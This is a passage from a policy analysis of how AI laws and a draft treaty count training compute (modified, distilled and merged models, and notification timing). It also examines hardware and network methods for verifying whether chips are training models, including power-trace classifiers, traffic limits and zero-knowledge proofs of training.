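For developers already above the threshold, the test is instead whether they have substantially modified a model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model, as it does for a new one. New York's RAISE Act has the same rule but sets no amount of compute for a substantial modification, and instead requires large developers to publish how they decide what qualifies. A developer can therefore choose a technically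 sensible test based on capability, but it can also choose a lenient one.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. Read literally, the definition could exclude a large new round of training if the developer deployed the resulting model in the same way as before.

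### Distillation

A company can also obtain much of a model's ability through distillation, by training a second model on the first one's outputs. No weights pass between the models, so the EU's one-third criterion doesn't apply, and the first model's training doesn't count toward the second model's total either.

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in 2025 would have covered some of these models through its $5 million rule for distillation. At the price implied by Chen and colleagues' figures, roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $5 million buys about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The distilled model in the previous section, at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would probably have escaped even this rule.

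The definition of distillation was also difficult to apply. An early text from the New York State Senate covered only supervised learning that produced a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A developer might have avoided the definition by training a model of the same size, or by using the larger model to score attempts in reinforcement learning. A regulator would also have had to test both models to decide whether their capabilities were similar, and compute rules are meant to avoid such testing.

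*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026. The amendment repealed the article that contained the distillation rule and replaced it with one that doesn't mention distillation.

### Four modifications in a row

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and publishes the weights. Four other companies then modify it, each starting from the previous company's version and using 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30% of the compute used for the original training.

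| Modification | Running total (FLOP) | Share of the first model's compute | Share of the total behind the version received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 1.92 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 23% |
| Third | 2.28 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 19% |
| Fourth | 2.64 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 16% |

Together, the modifications take 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the original training. No single modification exceeds one third of the original model's training compute, whether "the original model" means the first model or the version each company received. The final model might have little in common with the first, but under the indicative criterion none of the four companies is its provider.

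The Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different companies. They include the compute behind reused weights in a model's cumulative total, which is used to decide whether the model may pose systemic risk. A separate part determines when a modifier becomes a provider, and it refers only to the compute for "the modification".

All four rounds would belong to one model if the original developer had done them. The guidelines do not specify whether the same rounds done by a single outside company would count as one modification of 120% or four of 30%. The Commission should count them as one, since a company could otherwise avoid the criterion by dividing up its work.

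SB 1047 would have made each of the four companies the developer of a new covered model, because 3.6 × 10²⁵ is above its fixed cutoff. But in a chain of modifications at 2.9 × 10²⁵ each, none would have reached it. Erben and colleagues suggest adding up compute across companies when a second provider does large-scale post-training. That provider would notify the regulator once it was reasonably certain that the original training plus its own would exceed the threshold.

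The EU could close the gap by counting all modifications since the last version that had a provider. The second company would then become a provider, because the changes since the original would total 60% of the original's training compute. The count would restart from the second company's version, at 1.92 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The third company would add 19% and stay below the threshold. The fourth would bring the total to 37.5% and become a provider.

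This would burden some companies that make only small modifications. A company that added 4% after someone else's 30% would become responsible for a model it had barely changed, and it would need compute records from everyone who had modified the model before it. The Commission could exempt modifications below some minimum, perhaps 10%, but a long enough chain of small modifications would then avoid the rule again.

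### Merged and reused weights

A developer can also merge two or more models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should count the compute used to train all the combined weights. The guidelines don't explain what to do when the models share part of their training history.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes one copy on code and another on biology with 2 × 10²⁴ each, and merges the two copies by averaging their weights. Each copy has a total of 7 × 10²⁴, but adding the two totals to get 1.4 × 10²⁵ would count the base training twice. Erben and colleagues would count it once, for a total of 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. This is probably also the best reading of the Commission's rule, since the developer performed the base training only once.

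They apply the same principle when a developer averages several saved versions from a single training run. Each version contains all the earlier training, so only the compute added since the previous version is new.

For reused weights, by contrast, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component's training compute, because combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. For example, a developer can combine ten existing models into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. If each of the ten took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the sum is 10²⁶ FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count 10²⁵.

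| Case | Add every model's total | Count shared training once | Take the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned copies of one base model | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten independent models of 9 × 10²⁴ each | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |

In the second row, the combined model contains nine times the EU's threshold in training compute, yet taking the largest figure would put it below the threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. They know of no evidence that the practice would become common and would revisit the rule if it did.

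Adding up all the compute behind a merged model has the opposite fault, because the total rises much faster than the model's abilities. The rule could therefore discourage a useful technique, and merging parallel training branches is already standard practice at some developers. The Commission's approach still seems safer for a first filter. A developer whose total overstates its model's abilities can present evidence to the Commission and ask it not to classify the model as a systemic risk, whereas a regulator may never hear of a model whose total is too low.

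Erben and colleagues don't add up compute for an ensemble, in which separate models answer and software picks between them. A developer could therefore lower its total by keeping its models separate, although it would then have to run several of them.

### When a developer knows

The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. The date of notification therefore depends on what the provider knows and when. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a provider's knowledge improves.

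| Point in development | Time relative to training | What the developer knows | Drawback for notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before | Rough model size, most compute available | Very uncertain |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Design, amount of data | Still quite uncertain |
| Running small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | Methods may change |
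| Committing the resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Little time for regulators to prepare |
| Starting training | Day 0 | Actual use of resources | Late for prevention |
| Finishing training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | Too late for prevention |

They recommend the fourth point, when the estimate is reliable but the developer hasn't yet used most of the compute. Elsewhere in the study, they suggest giving notice three to four weeks before training, which by their table falls in the period of small-scale experiments. The difference matters to a regulator that needs a month to set up its tests.

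The two-week limit can leave the Commission with no warning before training begins. A developer that commits its chips three days before training could notify the Commission on the eleventh day of the run and still be on time. The Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to keep monitoring it afterwards if the estimate is below the threshold. They must report the estimate in the notification to two significant digits and explain their method. But before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can learn little about the actual risk from an early notice.

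The start of training would have mattered more under SB 1047, because before initially training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the training down. The transparency reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are due by the time of deployment, so the start date of a run matters much less for those reports.

### Training without a start date

Developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model instead of training it in separate runs. The first three points in the table may then disappear, because the developer already has a design, may not need new experiments, and may never commit resources to a particular run.

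Suppose a model has used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP so far and its developer adds 10²² a day. The model will reach the EU's threshold in 400 days. If the developer plans to continue indefinitely, it arguably knows this now and must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the developer renews the project's budget every three months, it could argue that it won't know for about a year.

Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notification when a developer commits to training that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. If that period were one year, the developer in the example would not have to notify immediately, because its projected total after 365 days is 9.65 × 10²⁴. It would have to notify 35 days later, when the threshold was a year away. This gives the regulator a predictable warning, as long as the developer can't shorten its official plans to avoid notifying.

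The Commission's broad definition of a model prevents developers from resetting the compute count with each update, but it also means the total can only rise. A developer that spent years replacing a model's outdated knowledge would eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if the model became no more capable. The problem is smaller for models already above the threshold, since their providers must assess risks continuously anyway.

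Developers could instead report on a fixed schedule. The RAISE Act already requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Regulators could ask for each model's running compute total on the same schedule, so nobody would have to decide when a run began. In the example, the developer would add about 9 × 10²³ FLOP between reports. That is tolerable for a reporting duty with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is nearly all the compute allowed under the draft treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

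## What instruments can tell about a workload

Quarterly compute totals would still be the company's own figures, and a company close to a limit has a reason to understate them. Inspectors could check the totals against the chips' power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic, and against the cloud provider's billing records if the company rents its chips. None of this evidence reveals a model's weights, training data or code. Several studies from 2026 test whether it can still show that a chip is training a model, a task researchers call workload classification.

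### Why training leaves a trace

A training step has a backward pass and a weight update, which inference lacks, and each makes different demands on the chip. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the power of individual chips ten times a second. In its traces, the forward pass produces a short burst of high power. The backward pass, which does twice as much arithmetic, lasts longer and varies more. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the update produces the clearest signal. It mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly.

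A large training run also repeats a cycle about once a second, in which the chips all compute at once and then pause to combine their results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which power falls by about 30% during each pause.

Inference has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which leaves it waiting for data from memory. Customers' requests arrive irregularly and servers mix them together, so power draw fluctuates without a regular cycle.

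The pattern of a chip's activity over time is more useful for identifying training than how hard the chip is working at any moment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 kinds of non-training work on one type of chip, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as merely processing it, so they argue that energy use will always reveal training. But this difference only helps an inspector who knows how many tokens the chips processed, which a power reading doesn't include.

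### Three experiments with real chips

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide without slowing down, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the large ones in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. They trained a program to classify the runs using labelled examples, then tested it on runs left out of those examples.

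Given 30 seconds of readings, the program classified workloads correctly 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training. It did about as well on chip models that were not in its examples. But no run used more than eight chips, so applying the result to a cluster of thousands is an extrapolation.

The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs hardware that prevents the operator from forging them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that would work without such hardware. Delays in a chip's responses reveal patterns of use even when an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the machine around it, but these patterns are weaker evidence than a classification of the workload.

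Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the trust problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million samples a second, while the chip ran 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Sampling that fast was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the rate. But inspectors need physical access to each chip and would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

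In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) studied the same type of chip, but the program learned what the operator's declared work looks like rather than what training looks like. It flagged anything other than the declared work, which was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

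The false-alarm figure is weak evidence because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. While a chip is writing answers, the data are compatible with anything from no false alarms to about six an hour. The model was also tiny, with 168 million weights, whereas a real service would run many models, and inspectors would have to record the normal work of each. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the check flagged all prompt reading. Inspectors must also control the recording process, since an operator who interfered with it could make the check ineffective.

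Kimpson also ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One classified 2.4% of the prompt reading as training and the other classified all of it as training, although prompt reading was the only kind of inference in their examples. A classifier that is highly accurate in one study may therefore be less accurate on another operator's software.

The classifiers by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp become less accurate when operators disguise the work, especially for light fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the weights. Kimpson's check worked against every disguise in the recordings, but the recordings did not include disguised light fine-tuning, the case in which the classifiers lost the most accuracy.

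### Meters on buildings and grids

Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a meter on a data centre's power supply, because inspectors could install and protect it more easily and a probe on each of tens of thousands of chips would be impractical. Their method tracks the pattern in power draw that training repeats about once a second, even as the pattern speeds up and slows down. In simulations, five minutes of readings, taken twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

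Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements, but they devised the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real power readings. Their method detects a periodic pattern, which bulk inference and permitted fine-tuning can also produce. They did not test the method on training that avoids synchronised steps.

A threshold also requires an estimate of how much computation took place, and power draw is much worse evidence of that. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power trace could fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's capacity at its declared precision, which is possible because chips run faster at lower precision. The figure fell to 5.9% under the conditions most favourable to the inspector, including the ability to re-run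 the declared work.

Electricity meters outside the data centre can help account for every chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls this completeness and distinguishes it from correctness, which means checking that declared chips do what the operator declared. A site with 16 H100 chips draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households, and it runs day and night. Most businesses close at night, and in one sample of large commercial buildings only 0.8% drew power that steadily, so an AI site with its own meter would stand out.

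Finding such a site does not require a definition of training. The 35 generating sites in the earlier example each draw about a megawatt, which would be easy to see on an electricity meter even if satellites missed the sites. But the meter would not show whether a site was serving customers or helping to train a model.

### Most flags can be wrong

Even when a classifier is 98% accurate, most of its flags can be wrong if covert training is rare. Suppose an inspector tests 10,000 chips once each with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, and 100 of them are training covertly. The classifier finds 98.9% of those, or about 99 chips. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303 chips. Only 99 of the 402 flags are correct, about one in four.

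| Chips training covertly, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In the study, 97% of flags were correct because most of the runs were training. For 90% of flags to be correct when 100 chips are training, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.11%, nearly thirty times lower than the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured.

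Repeated tests help if the errors are random. If the building meter were tested every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, it would wrongly flag an honest data centre about three times a day. By combining the readings over each day, Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Repetition doesn't help when honest work resembles training, because that work will resemble training in every test.

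A large training run uses many connected chips at once, so 99 flags in one cluster are more suspicious than 99 flags in different cities. But a large bulk inference job could also produce that many flags in one cluster, so an inspector should treat a flag as a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, not as proof of a breach.

### Records held by cloud providers

When the operator rents its chips, the provider's records can help check the explanation. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could roughly classify workloads from the data they already collect for billing. Providers could also ask customers to declare what they are running and compare the declarations with the records. More detailed technical data can allow finer classification. Heim and colleagues cite a program that distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs.

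Billing records have two advantages over a meter. They survive after the job has ended, and they include the number of chips and hours, from which an inspector can calculate a maximum amount of compute. In the earlier example, the company pre-trained its model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then ran a reinforcement-learning loop for 100 days, with 1,750 H100 chips updating the weights and 35,000 generating attempts. If every chip had run at top speed throughout, the maximum would be:

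- 1,750 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the updates
- 35,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the generation

If a rule counts only pre-training and updates, the total is at most 7.5 × 10²⁵, so the billing records show that the company stayed below 10²⁶. If generation counts too, the maximum is 3.75 × 10²⁶, and the records alone can't show whether the company stayed below 10²⁶. The inspector would also need to know how efficiently the generators ran and whether all their output went into training.

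The records would also be scattered. If the company rented from 35 providers, each would have records of only 1,000 chips, so a regulator would have to collect all the records and show that the accounts belonged to one customer.

### What the classifiers mean by "training"

A classifier can only learn the definition that researchers used to label its examples. Rahman and Tajdari's training examples include ordinary training on one chip, training spread across several chips, and light fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples are all forms of fine-tuning, and every trace contains at least one complete weight update. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete update. All three studies use "training" roughly as the operation criterion does, to mean computation that changes a model's weights.

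The instruments don't measure even this exactly. Kimpson included runs in which the software calculated every update and then discarded it, so the model never changed. The check also flagged every window from those runs.

Neither these studies nor the simulations of the building meter list generation for reinforcement learning among their workloads. LLM-PowerTrace covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Wang and colleagues use fine-tuning to represent training in general, and their overview of the dataset has no category for reinforcement learning.

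In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) of Nvidia studied the energy use of reinforcement learning by recording the power drawn by up to 80 chips running it. They label generation and training as separate phases. The two phases place different demands on the hardware, whether they run on the same chips or on separate groups.

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models. They estimate that the chips generating attempts drew about 600 watts each. The chips updating the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for new attempts. Morrison and colleagues call the generator "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment", yet they count its energy as part of training. It accounts for 87%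 of the energy used in the post-training stages specific to the larger reasoning model. A classifier's dataset would therefore label the generating chips as inference, while the developer's accounts would label them as training.

Nobody appears to have run the published classifiers on such a loop. They would probably label the generators as inference, because Rahman and Tajdari's inference examples include 264 runs of language models doing much the same work. They might also miss some of the updating, because in a loop like Olmo 3's, thirty seconds of readings from an updating chip would often show it idle. An inspector who expected training chips to draw the most power would look at the generators instead of the updating chips.

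When the same chips alternate between generating outputs and updating the model's weights in reinforcement learning, a brief test will usually fall during generation, which took 84–91% of the time in the loops that *History Rhymes* (2025) describes. Continuous monitoring of these chips should detect the updates. If separate chips handle generation, monitoring them will not detect any updates because they never perform any.

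Researchers could add generation for reinforcement learning as a separate category, and it might have a recognisable pattern. In Wang and colleagues' traces, power rises and falls regularly when many requests start together and finish at similar times, as they might in a training loop. But bulk inference could produce the same pattern, and none of these instruments records where the answers went.

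### What a perfect classifier could verify

Suppose an instrument always correctly detected whether a chip was training, as the classifiers define training. Combined with chip-hours and a good estimate of utilisation, its readings would give the compute used for weight updates, including the forward and backward passes behind them. For the company with the loop, that is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The instrument would classify the other 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used for generation, as inference.

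| Rule | What the instrument could verify | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU test for a general-purpose model, 10²³ | Nearly the whole total, since the test counts compute that contributes directly to weight updates | Which model the updates belong to |
| EU test for systemic risk, 10²⁵ | That the example company is over | For smaller developers, whether private synthetic data takes them over |
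| Test by Erben and colleagues | The updates | Which forward passes depended on the model's current state |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ of the example's total | The generation, which probably takes the company over |
| US Commerce Department proposal, 10²⁶ per run | The updates | Where one run ended and the next began |
| South Korea, 10²⁶ | The updates | Whether generation counts, which is a legal question |
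| EU one-third criterion for modified models | The compute used for the modification | The compute behind the original model |
| Draft treaty's ban above 10²⁴ | Most of what its definition covers | Which updates belong to the same run |

The instrument works best with narrow definitions. The draft treaty's operation criterion, for example, is close to what the classifiers detect. Under a broader definition, the instrument gives only a lower bound on the compute that counts. It could show that a model is over the EU's threshold for systemic risk if inspectors could tie the updates to that model, but it could never show that a model is under the threshold. California's rule is a worse fit for the example company, because the instrument would measure a total below the threshold when the legal total is probably above it.

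The instrument could also overcount training compute. The Olmo 3 team used 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 1.49 million went into the final training runs. The other 82% went into experiments, failed runs and tests of different settings. Much of that work presumably updated weights, so a perfect classifier would classify it as training. But the Commission lets companies leave experiments out of the count if they helped only through what people learnt from them. A regulator who added up all the flagged hours could therefore overstate the final models' compute several times over.

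The team also used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a separate supercomputer, with a different type of chip, to generate synthetic data. The classifier would label that work inference, whereas the Commission would count it toward training compute if the data were private. To correct either error, a regulator would need the developer's logs of which runs and data went into the released weights.

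## Schemes that permit only inference or declared workloads

An inspector with a developer's logs can check whether the chips did the logged work and whether that work is on a list of permitted jobs. These checks are easier than deciding whether a job is frontier training. Some treaty designs would permit only inference with approved models, and others would also permit training that the developer had declared in advance. All of these designs still need some definition, but usually a narrower one.

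### Approved workloads

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the basic method compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors test whether the register is accurate. The operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain to commit a violation.

How complete the register must be depends on the threshold. H100s running at 40% of their top speed reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out an undeclared training run of that size. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator could leave about 80% of them unexplained.

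Inspectors also need a way to recognise an approved job. Scher and Thiergart discuss one option, a signature based on high-level measurements such as power use. They expect this to be difficult if a well-resourced state tries to cheat. It becomes more feasible if inspectors can briefly see the code, because they can then record correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's check, which learned the operator's declared work and flagged everything else, is a small working example.

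Deciding how specifically to define the approved job is harder. If the approval is for "inference", the operator can run any model, including one it has just trained in secret. If the approval covers only one version of one model with particular software, the operator needs a new approval for every change. Cursor, which can release several versions of its model a day, could hardly operate under such a rule.

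Power measurements also have limited precision. Two models with the same design but different weights do the same arithmetic on the same amounts of data, so their power signatures should be almost identical. To tell an approved model from a fine-tuned copy, inspectors would have to check the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof processor, attached to each chip, that could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

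With a detailed description of a workload, regulators can settle some of the hard cases in distinguishing training from inference. For example, they don't need a general rule on whether fast weights count as weights if they can examine a model's software and decide whether to approve it.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Inspectors can learn more from the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a design for rival states that don't trust each other's hardware:

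1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic in and out of a group of chips. They send the inspectors only hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes.
2. The operator stores the data itself, with a list that matches each part of it to a declared job.
3. The inspectors later choose a random sample of the hashes.
4. Secure computers inside the data centre re-run the sampled jobs and compare the results with the recorded traffic. They release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

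The operator can't alter the data after the taps have sent the hashes, and doesn't know which jobs the inspectors will choose. An undeclared job that sends out its results also produces traffic that no declared job can reproduce.

If a fraction p of the work is false and inspectors check n random samples, the chance of finding at least one false sample is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an operator who cheats in 1% of the work, whatever the size of the site. But a FLOP limit is a fixed amount, so it is a smaller percentage of a larger site's capacity. For the 10,000-chip site above, inspectors must rule out cheating in 0.8% of a year's work, which takes about 370 checks. For a 200,000-chip site, the figure is 0.04%, which takes about 7,500 checks. Both numbers of checks are small for a service that handles millions of requests a day.

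This arithmetic assumes that every check on false work exposes it, which requires very exact re-runs. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If inspectors tolerate such differences, an operator can hide some information in them. Cankaya proposes that operators record the details that affect rounding, such as how many requests the chips processed together.

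*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record a cluster's traffic as evidence, but explicitly leaves aside which workloads regulators should permit and whether the declared ones comply. It also doesn't cover undeclared chips. Cankaya points out that checking whether a model is on an approved list is unambiguous, but deciding whether to add a new model takes judgement.

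In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed a rule that would make some of that judgement unnecessary. Every job would have to be reproducible from the approved weights, a small input and a limited amount of computation. An input of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. Reproducing a training step also requires the updated weights from the previous step, which take up about 2 terabytes for a model with 10¹² weights, a million times as much as the input. A limit on input size could therefore exclude large training runs without any definition of training.

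Engineers are starting to build such systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and combines network taps with re-running workloads.

### Limits on traffic between chips

A cruder approach is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. In large-scale training, copies of the model must combine their gradients, the changes the backward pass calculates for every weight, but copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other.

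Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use DeepSeek-R1 to compare the network traffic of training and inference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. The gradients for the model's 671 billion weights take up about 1.34 terabytes. A machine that sends and receives that amount every 10 seconds needs more than 250 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model, at 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs well over 100,000 times as much traffic.

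They tested this on four Nvidia A100 chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while a text service sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real scheme would need an exception for loading, perhaps through a server that inspectors trust.

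They also tried DiLoCo, a method that lets each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. It cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected it, because the occasional exchanges were far larger than anything in the text service. A hard limit without a monitor would have been less effective, because at 1 megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes takes only 28 hours to send, compared with 116 days for 10 terabytes.

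That test used a model with 8 billion weights. For a model with 10¹² weights, sending one full set of changes at two bytes per weight would take 23 days. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to frontier training for now, but better compression would weaken it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider progress in distributed training the main threat to the idea. Their prototype ran as software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings.

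The limit doesn't prevent training within a group, so regulators must decide how large a group can be. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips. Running at 40% of top speed, 128 H100s would take about 230 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶. A group of 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

Traffic limits constrain reinforcement-learning loops much less. The example company's generators produce 3 × 10¹³ tokens in 100 days. At two bytes per token, that is about 7 megabytes a second from all 35,000 chips. Each group of 72 chips would send about 14 kilobytes a second, far below a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

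New weights are harder to deliver. Even if only 1% of the model's weights changed, sending them to a group would take over five hours at that speed, so the limit would slow a loop that updates its generators often. If the generator's weights stay fixed, no new weights need to be sent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the method may not work for reinforcement learning and leave the question to later research.

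### Proof of declared training

Other schemes permit training but require the developer to prove what it did. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run had produced each snapshot, and the inspectors could re-run parts of that run.

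Recent systems for outsourced fine-tuning work similarly. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the client first commits to the data by publishing a hash of it. The provider then trains the model, records each step, and seals the records. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the records are sealed, then re-runs each one from the last version of the model saved before that step. The auditor can pick some steps at random and others because their readings look unusual.

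*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the model into blocks of layers and records the numbers that pass between them, so that a secure processor can re-run one block for a few steps instead of the whole model. *OVIG* (2026) addresses the rounding problem by comparing gradients and allowing for the differences that arise when honest work runs on different hardware.

These systems protect a client from a provider that skips work or does it badly. A regulator worries about the opposite, that a developer did more training than it declared. Proof that the declared run took place is no evidence against a second run, so the regulator still needs to know how the developer used its remaining chip-hours.

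Re-running samples gives only statistical assurance, and someone must either see the data or trust the hardware that processes it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that cryptographic proofs avoid both problems but take much more computation to produce. The relevant kind is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer show an inspector that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its private contents.

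Shavit thought such proofs were too inefficient for long training runs on large models. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it described as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for networks with tens of millions of weights. By 2026 another system, VeriLoRA, could prove a single step of light fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, but a frontier run has millions of steps on a much larger model.

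Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that inspectors can verify a training run without a proof of every operation. In their scheme, the developer commits to the model's design, the training data and the starting weights before the run. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results while network taps record the traffic between machines. Inspectors then pick random entries, and the developer proves that the declared procedure produced them. If 1% of the entries in a step are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

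The developer can also commit to a maximum amount of compute, F_max. Each step's proof then carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

Here F(t) is the total after step t, and F_step is the compute for one step, which follows from the declared design. The developer can't produce a valid proof for a step that exceeds the maximum.

This would be a much better check on a FLOP threshold than a company's own report, but it is only a proposal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The running total includes only the steps of the declared run, not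 the compute used to produce the training data.

Each scheme has a narrower question than "is this frontier training?", but someone still has to write part of the definition.

| Scheme | What the operator declares | What inspectors check | What regulators still have to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved signatures | The jobs it will run | Whether measurements match those jobs | Which jobs to approve, and how much variation to allow |
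| Recording and re-running | Every job, with its inputs and outputs | Whether random samples reproduce the recorded traffic | Which declared jobs comply |
| Traffic limits | Which chips form each group | How much data passes between groups | The size of a group and the limit |
| Proof of training | The model design, data, starting weights and maximum compute | Whether random steps follow the declaration | Which computation counts toward the maximum |
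| Inference only | The models and software it will run | Whether outputs come from those models | Which models to approve, and what users may do with the outputs |

### Inference-only agreements

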